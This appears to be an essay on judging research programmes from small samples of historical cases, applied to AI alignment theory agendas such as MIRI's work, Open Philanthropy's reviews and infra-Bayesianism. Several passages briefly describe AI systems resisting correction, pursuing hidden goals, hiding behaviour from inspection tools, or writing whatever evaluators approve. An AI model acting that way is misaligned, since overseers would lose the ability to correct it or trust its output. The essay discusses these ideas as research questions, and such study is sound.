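A standard correction for testing twenty traits is to divide the threshold of 0.05 by twenty, giving 0.0025. With five survivors and eight failures, a trait can meet this threshold only if every survivor has it and no failure does. The p-value is then 0.0008, but a single failure with the trait raises it to 0.0047. The correction also requires an accurate count of the traits considered, and someone who has read history for years may have no idea how many they considered.

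The size of the historical record makes it easy to find successes that seem to support a proposed predictor. Faust and Meehl (2002), in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions*, point out that if there are tens of thousands of scientific episodes to choose from, even an approach that works 1% of the time will supply hundreds of successes. A poor method that everyone uses can also have more successes than a good method that few people try. Faust and Meehl recommend checking whether a predictor still works on new cases. This is hard to do with famous programmes, because the person who proposes the predictor usually knows all of them already.

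### Testing the adviser's record

The foundation could instead ignore the trait and test whether the adviser's forecasts are any good. Suppose the adviser repeatedly predicts which of two programmes will do better, so that guessing would be right half the time. To tell a true hit rate of $p$ from 50%, with a 5% risk of crediting a guesser with skill and an 80% chance of recognising real skill, the number of forecasts needed is roughly

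$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

It takes about 150 resolved forecasts to distinguish a hit rate of 60% from chance. A hit rate of 70% would take about 37, and one of 55% more than 600. An adviser who judged five pairs of programmes a year would need thirty years to make 150 forecasts, and the foundation would then have to wait for the last outcomes. Thirteen historical cases are therefore too few to show that someone has a modest skill at judging programmes.

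### Traits coded after the outcome

All these calculations take the adviser's table as correct, but the adviser filled it in knowing which theories had survived. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of real but little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The two groups also judged different facts in the account to be relevant.

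Someone who knows that a theory survived may likewise, in good faith, count two polite letters as early outside interest, but dismiss the same letters in the file of a theory that failed. With so few cases, such judgements can change the results a great deal. If the adviser decides that one of the four failures recorded as having T didn't have it, the p-value drops from 0.098 to 0.044. If the adviser reclassifies two, the p-value drops to 0.016 and the mathematicians' chance rises from 16% to 24%.

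Professional philosophers make such mistakes too. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, notes that Lakatos wrote as if Prout had known that chlorine's atomic weight was about 35.5 and still believed that atomic weights were whole numbers. Prout actually thought it was 36, as Lakatos admitted in a footnote. Anyone who relied on the main text would credit Prout's programme with defying a known anomaly. Schindler also describes a dispute about caloric, the fluid that some scientists once believed to be the substance of heat. The philosopher Stathis Psillos argued that these scientists had not relied on the fluid's existence for their successful predictions. Other scholars checked the sources and showed that the scientists had relied on it.

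The caloric case also shows that later readers can correct a coding error if the documents survive. Meehl argues in *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992) that historians of science are fairly well placed in this respect, because scientists usually write down their observations at the time, whereas a psychiatrist often has to rely on a patient's memory of distant events. The adviser could therefore define T in writing, remove everything dated after a programme's tenth year from its file, and give the files to coders who don't know how the programmes ended. This would work for obscure programmes but not for continental drift, because anyone competent to read the file would recognise it.

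### Cases that share people and ideas

The calculations also treat each theory as a separate piece of evidence. Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, describes Copernicus, Tycho Brahe, Kepler and Galileo as a single group whose members each had to take the others' work into account. An adviser who counted Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo as three survivors would mostly be counting the same success three times.

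If every pair of $n$ cases has the same correlation $r$, they provide about as much information about how common a trait is as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.3, the adviser's five survivors are worth about 2.3 independent ones. As a rough guide, that would lower the bottom of the interval for T from 48% to about 20%. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help much, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which here is 3.3. The adviser would learn more from one theory in a distant field than from ten more with the same founders, journals and funders.

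Dependence affects tests of forecasting skill in the same way. If the forecasts come in groups of ten, with each group covering one field, and forecasts within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the foundation needs about 420 forecasts instead of 150.

### A changing reference class

The adviser counts a programme as a survivor only if it is at least thirty years old, so the adviser is always learning from older science. McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, cites the historian Derek de Solla Price's estimate that science doubles in size every ten to fifteen years. If it still doubles every fifteen years, three-quarters of all research is less than thirty years old and about 90% is less than fifty.

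Ludwig Fahrbach used this growth to answer Larry Laudan's list of thirteen theories that succeeded for a time before scientists abandoned them. Laudan had meant the list to show that success is poor evidence of truth. Fahrbach objected that the examples came from the earliest 10% of scientific work and so weren't representative. The list may therefore not apply to modern theories, but many of these haven't yet had time to fail, so we can't conclude from Fahrbach's objection that they will last.

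A trait can also keep its name while its meaning changes. Pitt gives the example of observation. Galileo looked at Jupiter's moons through a telescope, while astronomers now also count a picture of the moon Io that a spacecraft encoded and transmitted and computers on Earth rebuilt. Pitt argues that explanation, evidence and experiment have changed in similar ways, and doubts that we can learn anything about present concerns from the past. This doubt goes too far for forecasters, who need only a rough similarity that still predicts, but it is a good reason to distrust old likelihood ratios. For example, papers now collect more citations than in 1980, so early outside citations may no longer distinguish the programmes that survive.

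### Pitt's dilemma and the replies

Philosophers of science have long used historical cases to support general claims about how science works. Pitt argues that this puts them in a dilemma. If they choose a case because it illustrates a claim, it may fit the claim only because they selected it that way. If they start from the case instead, it is unreasonable to generalise from one example, "or even two or three".

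Schindler treats these as two separate problems, bias and generalising from too few cases. He thinks the profession can mostly manage bias, because referees and rivals have good reason to point out badly chosen cases. He finds generalising harder and doubts that statistics can solve the problem, because historical cases differ in importance and each takes a long time to reconstruct. But he argues that philosophers mostly make modest claims, for instance that one kind of reasoning is common in science, and that they can still learn a lot from arguing over a single case. For example, several have reinterpreted Ignaz Semmelweis's discovery of the cause of childbed fever, each trying to account for more of what he did.

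This is a fair defence of what philosophers do, but it doesn't help the foundation. Twenty papers on Semmelweis may settle how he reasoned, but they still provide only one case from which to estimate how often such reasoning succeeds. Even calling something "common" is a claim about how often it happens.

In *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, Burian uses cases to find out how scientists solve particular kinds of problem, such as how researchers from several disciplines can correct one another's biases by detecting the same thing in independent ways. He gives up the aim that causes the trouble, testing universal claims about scientific method, because he doesn't think there is a single method.

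McAllister denies that there is a dilemma. He argues that social scientists use case studies to come up with hypotheses, which they then test by counting across many cases. On this view, the adviser's five survivors are a good reason to investigate early outside interest, but not a good reason to fund anything. That seems right, and it answers both halves of Pitt's dilemma, because how someone arrived at a hypothesis hardly matters if the test uses other cases. However, those other cases have to be available.

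### Testing theories of scientific change

In the 1980s Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan organised the largest attempt to test philosophers' claims about science against history. They complained that Kuhn, Lakatos and others had used history to build theories of scientific change but had not tested them systematically. Their team extracted about 250 claims from the work of Kuhn, Feyerabend, Lakatos and Larry Laudan, and restated them in neutral language to make them comparable. They then commissioned historians and philosophers to test 32 of the claims against particular episodes. They published the results in *Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan 1988), including studies of Galileo's support for Copernicus and Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether.

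The project improved on choosing a favourite example, because the claims were written down before the contributors began. But the team did not choose the episodes at random. Perry (2022) points out that all of them came from the physical sciences and that a single author judged each one, in a seminar handout titled *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*.

McAllister's main objection is that nearly all of the 32 claims were about correlations, which no single episode can test. One claim was that younger scientists are the first to accept a revolutionary theory. A few early converts, young or old, can't show whether that is true. C. E. Perrin, the contributor who tested this claim, therefore counted cases, as McAllister recommends. He recorded when each of 69 French chemists accepted the oxygen theory of combustion and how old they were, and concluded that the claim was false.

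Perrin took his method from David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, who had studied how 67 British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. Those who accepted evolution within ten years averaged 39.6 years old in 1859, compared with 48.1 for those who did not. But age explained less than 10% of the variation in who accepted it, and among those who did, the older scientists changed their minds as quickly as the younger ones.

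These are much better tests than a story about one stubborn professor, but they cover only two revolutions, which is a small sample for a claim about revolutions in general. The 67 British scientists all responded to the same book, and many read one another's opinions of it, so we can't tell from their responses whether age matters more in other controversies.

Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, liked the basic idea of testing models of science against history, but questioned the value of checking a long list of separate claims taken from a few philosophers' writings. A claim can lose its point outside the theory it belonged to. Long lists also bring back the problem of searching for traits, because a team that tests 32 false claims, with a 5% risk of wrongly confirming each, should expect to confirm one or two.

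The project had another limitation for forecasting. One of its claims was that how scientists judge a theory depends on whether it solves problems it wasn't invented to solve, which is close to Zahar's definition of a new fact. Even a perfect test of this claim would show only what scientists value. Learning whether they are right to value it would require checking whether such theories last longer than others.

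### Meehl's random sample

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed to check that. He had spent much of his career comparing the predictions of experienced clinicians with those of simple formulas. He counted about 175 studies that made this comparison, and the clinicians almost never did better. Meehl thought judging a theory was the same kind of task, because a scientist has to weigh simplicity, breadth, accuracy and other virtues that often conflict and are only loosely related to success, and people do this badly in their heads.

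He therefore wanted researchers to draw theories at random from the history of science, score each one on measurable traits, and see which traits went with long-term survival. He advised them to sample "mini-theories", such as how chlorophyll works or how tuberculosis spreads, rather than the grand theories of Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Faust and Meehl say that some fields contain hundreds or thousands of mini-theories, which would solve the problem of small samples.

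Faust and Meehl describe one possible score, which rewards accurate predictions that could easily have been wrong:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\text{predicted value} - \text{observed value}|}{\text{range of possible values}}$$

If a comet could return at any time within 75 years and a theory's prediction is off by one month, the theory scores 0.999, but a random guess would score 0.67 on average. The score also depends heavily on what counts as possible, and people who know the outcome might disagree about that.

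The same method could improve grant review. Reviewers would rate each proposal on many separate traits, and researchers would later work out which ratings had predicted success. Faust and Meehl cite a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors rated biopsy slides from patients with a terminal illness. The doctors' overall judgments of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined some of their more specific ratings did so modestly well. If reviewers, like these doctors, notice useful things but combine them badly, a funder could get better forecasts from the reviewers it already has. An agency usually sees results only from the proposals it funded, which restricts the range of proposals it can learn from, so Faust and Meehl suggest following proposals that one agency rejected and another funded unchanged.

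Meehl's plan has two weaknesses. He suggested drawing the sample from textbooks and standard treatises, and excluding theories that were abandoned before many experiments had tested them. That would remove most of the early failures, which funders most need to recognise. He also said he would discard one of his own indexes if a dozen theories from various fields showed a negligible correlation between the index and survival. With twelve theories, a conventional test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about six times in ten, so he could easily discard a useful index.

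The larger problem is that the work remained mostly a proposal. Ten years after Meehl's paper, he and Faust wrote that most of the methods had yet to be developed. A sample of mini-theories, however large, might not reveal much about programmes that take decades and employ hundreds of people. Faust and Meehl expected only some predictors to carry over from one field to another, and said that studies would be needed to find out which.

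### When a mechanism outweighs a count

The best defence of arguing from a few cases is that when people know how a trait brings about an outcome, one case can be enough, and sometimes they need none. Minsky and Papert, for example, proved that no perceptron whose units each see only a small patch can tell whether a figure is in one piece, so they didn't have to build a sample of perceptrons to find out.

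Single cases are especially strong evidence against a claim that one thing is impossible without another. Meehl describes a theory that defined anxiety as a learned part of the response to pain. Doctors know of a few children who were born unable to feel pain but still fear strangers and separation from their mothers. These few cases were enough to refute the definition, and a survey of thousands of ordinary children would have added no useful evidence.

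McAllister's example of combining the two approaches is John Snow's work on cholera in London in the 1850s. Snow first studied a small number of people closely. He noticed that the disease attacked the gut first, which suggested that people swallowed its cause. Few people in buildings with a private water supply fell ill, so he inferred that contaminated water spread the disease. He then compared large numbers of households with different suppliers. His 1855 report gave 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by a company that drew water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, compared with 37 per 10,000 houses supplied by a company that drew it upstream.

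The mechanism made Snow's few cases more informative than so small a number would usually be. Twenty irrelevant traits might have distinguished his first patients from their neighbours, but hardly any of them would have explained why the illness began in the gut. A mechanism can therefore narrow the possible causes before anyone counts cases.

Plausible mechanisms are easy to invent, so finding one for T adds little support. The adviser could say that programmes often end when the founding group loses its money or its leader, and that outsiders who already understand the theory can keep it going until someone finds a use for it. If the five survivors had all lacked outside interest, the adviser could have said that isolation protected them from fashion.

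Even a real mechanism may have a small effect. Suppose that, of 100 programmes without outside interest, 10 survive, 27 fail because they lose their funding and 63 fail because nobody finds a use for them. If outsiders would rescue half of the 27, and rescued programmes did as well as the 73 that never lost their funding, about two more programmes would survive, raising the chance of survival from 10% to 12%. The adviser would be right about how outsiders help but would have little reason to change the forecast. The mechanism has to act on the most common cause of failure to make a large difference.

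The adviser can look for several kinds of evidence that the mechanism is real, starting with the five cases themselves. If outsiders sustained these theories by working on them when the founders had no money, they should have published papers in those years. If the founders never lost their funding, or the outsiders cited the theory without working on it, something else saved the programme.

The mechanism also predicts that outside interest will matter most for programmes that lost their funding and very little for those that never did. It should matter more when the outsiders had independent salaries than when they relied on the same grant. These predictions are less likely to hold by luck than the bare claim that survivors have T, especially if the adviser writes them down before checking them.

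Outsiders might also be drawn to theories that were going to succeed anyway. T would then be a symptom of a good theory rather than a cause of its survival. The foundation could still use T to forecast, as a sailor uses a barometer, but the adviser could no longer argue from mechanism and would again have to rely on thirteen cases. T would also stop predicting survival if funders began paying people to take an interest.

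An experiment could separate these possibilities. The foundation could take forty of its programmes, choose twenty at random, and pay a few outsiders per programme to spend a year learning its theory. Good theories would be equally common in both groups, on average, so a lasting difference would have to come from the outsiders. With only twenty programmes in each group, the foundation would detect a large effect on survival but not a small one, and it would have to wait thirty years for the result. It could check the first step in the mechanism much sooner by counting how many outsiders were still working on the theory two years after their funding ended.

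## How alignment theory agendas have been judged and what happened to them

The record of judgments on alignment theory agendas is small, and most of it concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to full-time mathematical research on alignment in 2013, when few others worked on it. A large funder had outsiders review the research, and MIRI has published several assessments of itself. These judgments differ sharply, partly because the judges had different kinds of payoff in mind.

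### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that before trusting a machine smarter than its makers, people need a formal description of the problem they want it to solve, as well as successful tests. They drew a comparison with chess, where Claude Shannon described ideal play in 1950 as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but without that description it would be hard to justify confidence in the shortcuts chess programs take.

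MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper on each of the agenda's six topics. Four were about reliable reasoning: how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has no time to prove, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The other two were how to build a machine that tolerates its programmers' mistakes and how to give it good goals.

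Soares and Fallenstein expected that solving the problems in their agenda would help people design safe systems, whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. Nobody can score that forecast, because it has no deadline and compares the future with one in which nobody solved the problems. But they also chose topics they thought people could make progress on immediately, and stated some as open technical problems. A funder could have asked in 2014 for the probability that MIRI would solve each of those problems by 2020.

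MIRI did get a result on one topic, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Under the ordinary rules of probability, a reasoner must give every provable statement a probability of 1, even if the proof would take a million years to find. MIRI's researchers first found one method that kept probabilities consistent with known logical relations between statements, and another that learned from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. Simple versions of the two methods conflicted. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues combined the advantages of both in "logical induction", which treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. No quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount.

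MIRI's *New paper* (2016), an announcement from that July, claims "substantial progress" on the agenda, including "a major breakthrough" on this topic.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Within weeks, Open Philanthropy published a much less favourable verdict. It had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent them to four technical advisers and eight academics, though only two people reviewed logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and compared its total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years.

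The two appraisals used different standards. MIRI counted progress on problems it had chosen itself. Open Philanthropy's reviewers asked how difficult and novel the results were, and its advisers also asked whether the problems mattered.

The advisers made one forecast that was nearly specific enough to score. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The forecast has a condition and a deadline of 2036, but no probability or definition of "useful".

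The best forecasts in the episode came from MIRI's executive director. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published an email he had sent before the reviews began, with probabilities that outside reviewers would call each paper good, bad or "meh". He gave one paper on logical uncertainty a 20% chance of "good", its companion 8%, and a paper on computer-checked proofs 10%. The reviewers were unimpressed by the first two, but the proof paper's only outside reviewer thought it technically impressive. If that counts as "good", Soares's Brier score is

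$$\frac{0.20^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.90^2}{3} \approx 0.29$$

This score is slightly worse than he would have got by saying 50% every time, but nearly all of the error comes from one reviewer's opinion of one paper. Without that paper, the score would be 0.02. A fourth paper got very mixed reviews, so his forecast for it can't be scored. Soares was more clearly right about what the reviews would say. He predicted complaints that the companion paper ignored standard simplifications, and one reviewer made that complaint.

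MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that techniques people could use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with the techniques themselves. If he was right, poor reviews were about as likely for good work as for bad, so the likelihood ratio was near one. But MIRI could use the same argument to excuse any poor review. Soares suggested the fairer test of watching whether MIRI went on to solve its problems.

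In 2017, after an outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction, Open Philanthropy thought the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extremely valuable results had become much stronger. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records a new grant of $3.75 million over three years.

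One review is weak evidence, as the Norwegian funders' data showed. Even if only one qualified reviewer in ten would love the work, a funder that consults thirteen has a 75% chance of finding at least one who does. However, Open Philanthropy needed only a small chance of a very large payoff to justify the money. It had also made more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. So it raised MIRI's funding from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, although it never forecast that the research would probably succeed. When it gave MIRI a further $2.65 million over two years, it described the pros and cons as much the same as before.

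### MIRI's verdicts on its own research

In 2017 MIRI began a separate and mostly secret project to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was too slow, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive.

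Soares's verdict was on the 2017 project, not the 2014 agenda. In the same statement, MIRI named two new pieces as its most interesting public theory that year. The admission of failure is more credible than a claim of success would have been, because MIRI had an interest in telling donors that the project was going well. But the verdict is hard to check as a forecast, because MIRI moved people off the project, which made failure more likely, and outsiders can't read most of the work.

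In January 2024, MIRI (2024) was pessimistic about the whole field. It thought alignment research "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and made policy and public communication its priorities. Staff member Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which had continued the kind of theoretical work in the 2014 agenda, would leave that June. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling extinction "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

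None of these statements gives a probability. They also apply only if there is no international agreement of the kind MIRI was campaigning for, and nobody could score them if humanity went extinct. The January statement contains one forecast that can be scored. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Their median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52.

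Some people at MIRI still thought well of the theory. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This claim is about how widely people adopted the ideas, so it is compatible with MIRI's view that alignment research has been too slow to be useful.

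The team's work has since restarted elsewhere. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* a group of five at the research organisation Resolution, including Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both formerly of MIRI. Their projects include a theory of concepts and better foundations for game theory.

### Eight proposals and three kinds of payoff

Groups other than MIRI also produced formal proposals before 2021. The table lists eight of the best known, and its last three columns show whether each was accepted, taken up and used. A proposal counts as accepted if researchers generally regard it as a good account of the idealised problem it addresses, and as taken up if people were still developing it in 2024 or later. Readers could reasonably dispute several entries.

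| Proposal | Idea | Aim | Accepted? | Taken up? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (2014) | An agent that lets people correct it or switch it off | Stop AI from resisting correction | No, the first paper found no full solution | Yes | The idea, not the mathematics |
| Logical induction (2016) | Probabilities for unproved claims, set like market prices | Explain good reasoning with limited computing time | Yes, for ideal reasoners | Yes, by a few people | No |
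| Quantilizers (2016) | Choose at random among the best few percent of ordinary actions | Avoid extreme ways of achieving a goal | No, it assumes ordinary actions are fairly safe | A little | No |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | A game in which human and machine share a goal that only the human knows | Have machines learn what people want | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Impact measures (about 2017) | A penalty for side effects | Prevent damage nobody thought to forbid | No, there is no agreed measure | Little since the early 2020s | No |
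| Debate (2018) | Two AI systems argue and a person judges | Supervise answers that people can't check directly | Undecided, with mixed experiments | Yes | In experiments only |
| Causal influence diagrams (2019) | Graphs of what an agent observes, controls and values | Find harmful incentives before building a system | Yes, for ideal agents | Yes | By researchers, not AI developers |
| Mesa-optimisation (2019) | A trained model may pursue a different goal from the one its makers trained it on | Describe a way that training can go wrong | Disputed | Yes | The idea |

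Whether MIRI's corrigibility paper has been used depends on what counts as use. In its published constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine people's ability to correct them, the property that the paper tried to formalise. But Anthropic trains for this with written principles and examples, and no developer is known to use the paper's equations. Developers also test models for hidden goals, a danger that the mesa-optimisation paper described in detail, although people had worried about something like it before.

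The number of survivors therefore ranges from seven to none. The intervals below treat the eight as a random sample.

| What counts as survival | Survivors out of 8 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody still develops it | 7 | 47% to over 99% |
| Researchers accept it for its idealised problem | 2 | 3% to 65% |
| AI developers use the idea | 2 | 3% to 65% |
| AI developers use the mathematics | 0 | 0% to 37% |

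Researchers accept two of the proposals, but developers use ideas from two others. A correct forecast in 2019 of which theories would hold up would therefore not have identified the ones that influenced practice.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the eight are not a random sample. They are famous, so the figure of seven is a poor guide to how often an ordinary proposal stays active. They are also not independent, since MIRI published three of them and some of its researchers helped write the mesa-optimisation paper. If each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the eight would provide about as much evidence as 2.6 independent cases. The oldest is only about twelve years old, which is early to write off a piece of mathematics. The table still supports the modest claim that well-known alignment theories have attracted followers far more often than they have produced mathematics that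 developers use.

### Current opinion

Most evidence about which agendas are still active comes from annual lists. The research consultancy Arb Research published the third of these in 2025, with about 800 links. Its staff spent roughly two hours on each entry and say they mostly capture work that is easy to write papers about. They still found people working on machines that settle for "good enough" results, the aim behind quantilizers, and on how AI assistants learn human preferences, the subject of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

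The theory agendas have few staff compared with the rest of the field. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting existing models by improving their output. Gillen's team has five people. A theory with so few people working on it can look stagnant simply because nobody has had time to develop it.

The 2024 edition moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate list, and kept a "graveyard" for those known to be inactive. This helps forecasters because it records failures as they happen. The lists can't yet show how often agendas stop producing public work or how often they resume, but after ten more editions someone could estimate both. An agenda may also stop for reasons other than being wrong.

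Polls are less informative. CaML, a research group, asked a panel of 15 alignment researchers and the readers of an online forum whether they agreed with various statements, for example that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings. One reader declined to answer because his views on many of the questions could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He suggested making the questions precise enough for a forecasting site. Another reader thought agent foundations was neglected relative to everything else and that "barely anyone is trying". Neglect can be a good reason to fund a research programme, but it doesn't make the programme more likely to succeed.

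### Working and working in time

MIRI's later verdicts are mainly about speed. A theory might be correct and eventually useful but arrive after people have already built the systems it was meant for. Let $v$ be the chance that a theory can ever be made useful, $m$ the average number of years this would take at today's pace, $t$ the number of years until advanced AI, and $s$ the factor by which AI speeds up the research. If a workable theory is equally likely to be finished in any year of work, then

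$$P(\text{useful in time}) = v\left(1 - e^{-st/m}\right)$$

Forecasts of $t$ can differ by almost two decades. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May, gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Some of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

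Suppose that $v$ is 30% and $m$ is 20 years.

| Advanced AI arrives in | No speed-up | Research three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 8% | 18% |
| 2050 | 21% | 29% |

Two people who agree completely about the mathematics could therefore forecast 8% and 29%. Much of the apparent disagreement about agent foundations may be of this kind. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the work would help if deep learning led to transformative AI soon. Gillen, who led the announcement of a team doing that work, also thinks it "unlikely to be very useful" if superintelligence comes soon, and ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above most technical research. He continues because the knowledge would be valuable if there is more time.

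Readers of MIRI's January 2024 statement objected that $m$ might be much smaller than it looks. One argued that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as it did for Newton, Darwin and Einstein, and that only 10 to 20 people had attempted original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The first point relies on three famous successes, but the second is good, since a few similar attempts can't show that a problem is intractable.

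### Whether anyone can recognise good conceptual work

The speed-up $s$ depends on whether people can tell good AI-written research from bad. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that this will be harder for conceptual alignment research than for empirical work. Researchers can check an empirical claim with an experiment and a formal one by verifying the proof. To check a conceptual claim, such as that a definition captures what we mean by an agent's goals, they mostly have to think about it, which he considers a weaker test. As evidence, he points out that people still disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

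The reviews of MIRI fit this account. Paul Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics for longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI of Open Philanthropy's advisers. The reviews give no way to tell whether his optimism reflected deeper understanding, as Open Philanthropy suggested, or the tendency of specialists to favour their own subject.

Cole, Cole and Simon found that reviewers disagreed at least as much in physics as in the social sciences, so disagreement alone doesn't show that conceptual work is special. But experiments eventually expose many of physicists' mistakes. Conceptual alignment research mostly lacks that correction, so its reviewers may stay wrong for longer even if they initially disagree no more than physics reviewers do.

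Carlsmith himself considers another reply, that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must already believe that people can recognise a solution. He answers that we usually have good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right. We may not have that reason with an AI system, which could write whatever its evaluators tend to approve. The agents in Tian and colleagues' tests showed a mild version of this problem, since their answers became more persuasive but little more accurate.

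Alignment theory also contains a lot of mathematics, which computers can check. But a proof checker can't test whether the theorems are about the right problem, and Open Philanthropy's advisers rejected MIRI's agenda because of doubts about that rather than errors in the proofs.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful because he thinks AI systems could first do a great deal of empirical research, including research on how to evaluate the harder, conceptual kind. But if people spend a quarter of a project's time deciding whether its ideas are right, and AI can't shorten that part, the project can go at most four times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else.

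### Infra-Bayesianism as a test case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, is a good current agenda for trying the methods from earlier sections because its milestones are public. MIRI praised it in its 2020 statement as one of two pieces of theory. A draft of Kosoy's earlier work was among the papers Open Philanthropy sent out for review in 2016. It got very mixed reviews, and a revised version appeared in a journal four years later.

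The agenda starts from a weakness in ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner divides its belief among complete hypotheses about the world, and the usual guarantees that it will learn require one of them to be true. The real world is too complicated to meet that requirement. Suppose a learner sees a string of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern it can represent. If each of its hypotheses makes a definite but wrong claim about the other digits, it may never learn that every second digit is 0.

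Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. "Every second digit is 0" becomes the set $C$ of all probability distributions that obey the rule, whatever they imply about the other digits. The agent then chooses the action $a$ with the best guaranteed result, where $U$ is how much it values an outcome:

$$\max_a \; \min_{\mu \in C} \; E_\mu[\,U \mid a\,]$$

If a bet on the next 0 always pays $1 and a bet on one of the other digits could pay anything from nothing to $3, the agent bets on the 0.

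In Lakatos's terms, the programme's hard core is the use of sets of distributions with this worst-case rule. The protective belt contains the technical conditions on the sets, and the positive heuristic is to rebuild the theory of machine learning on this foundation, one setting at a time. In 2024 Kosoy proved limits on how much such a learner loses while learning, for simple problems of repeated choice. In 2025 she and Appel proved similar limits for a much broader class of problems, so the programme has made theoretical progress.

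The equivalent of empirical progress is harder to show. Hallett's criterion requires the theory to solve independent problems that it wasn't designed to solve. MIRI suggested in 2020 that the theory seemed applicable to decision theory, to reasoning about one's own existence as evidence, and to agents that are part of their environment. These problems are older than the theory, but people in the same small community had worked on them for years and hoped for a framework that would handle them, so they are not clearly independent. Lakatos's test supports at most the claim that the programme was still producing more general theorems in 2025. That is a favourable appraisal, but no AI developer is known to use the programme's work.

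A supporter might argue instead from resemblance. Logical induction and causal influence diagrams, the two accepted theories in the table of eight, both came with theorems about ideal agents, and so does infra-Bayesianism. But so did corrigibility, quantilizers, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and debate. If six of the eight proposals have the trait and it has nothing to do with acceptance, both accepted theories will still have it 54% of the time. With add-one smoothing, the likelihood ratio is

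$$\frac{(2+1)/(2+2)}{(4+1)/(6+2)} = \frac{0.75}{0.625} = 1.2$$

This raises infra-Bayesianism's chance of acceptance from 25%, since researchers accept two of the eight agendas, to 29%. The same argument can't be applied to practical use of the mathematics, because no agenda in the table has achieved it and there are therefore no successes to compare infra-Bayesianism with.
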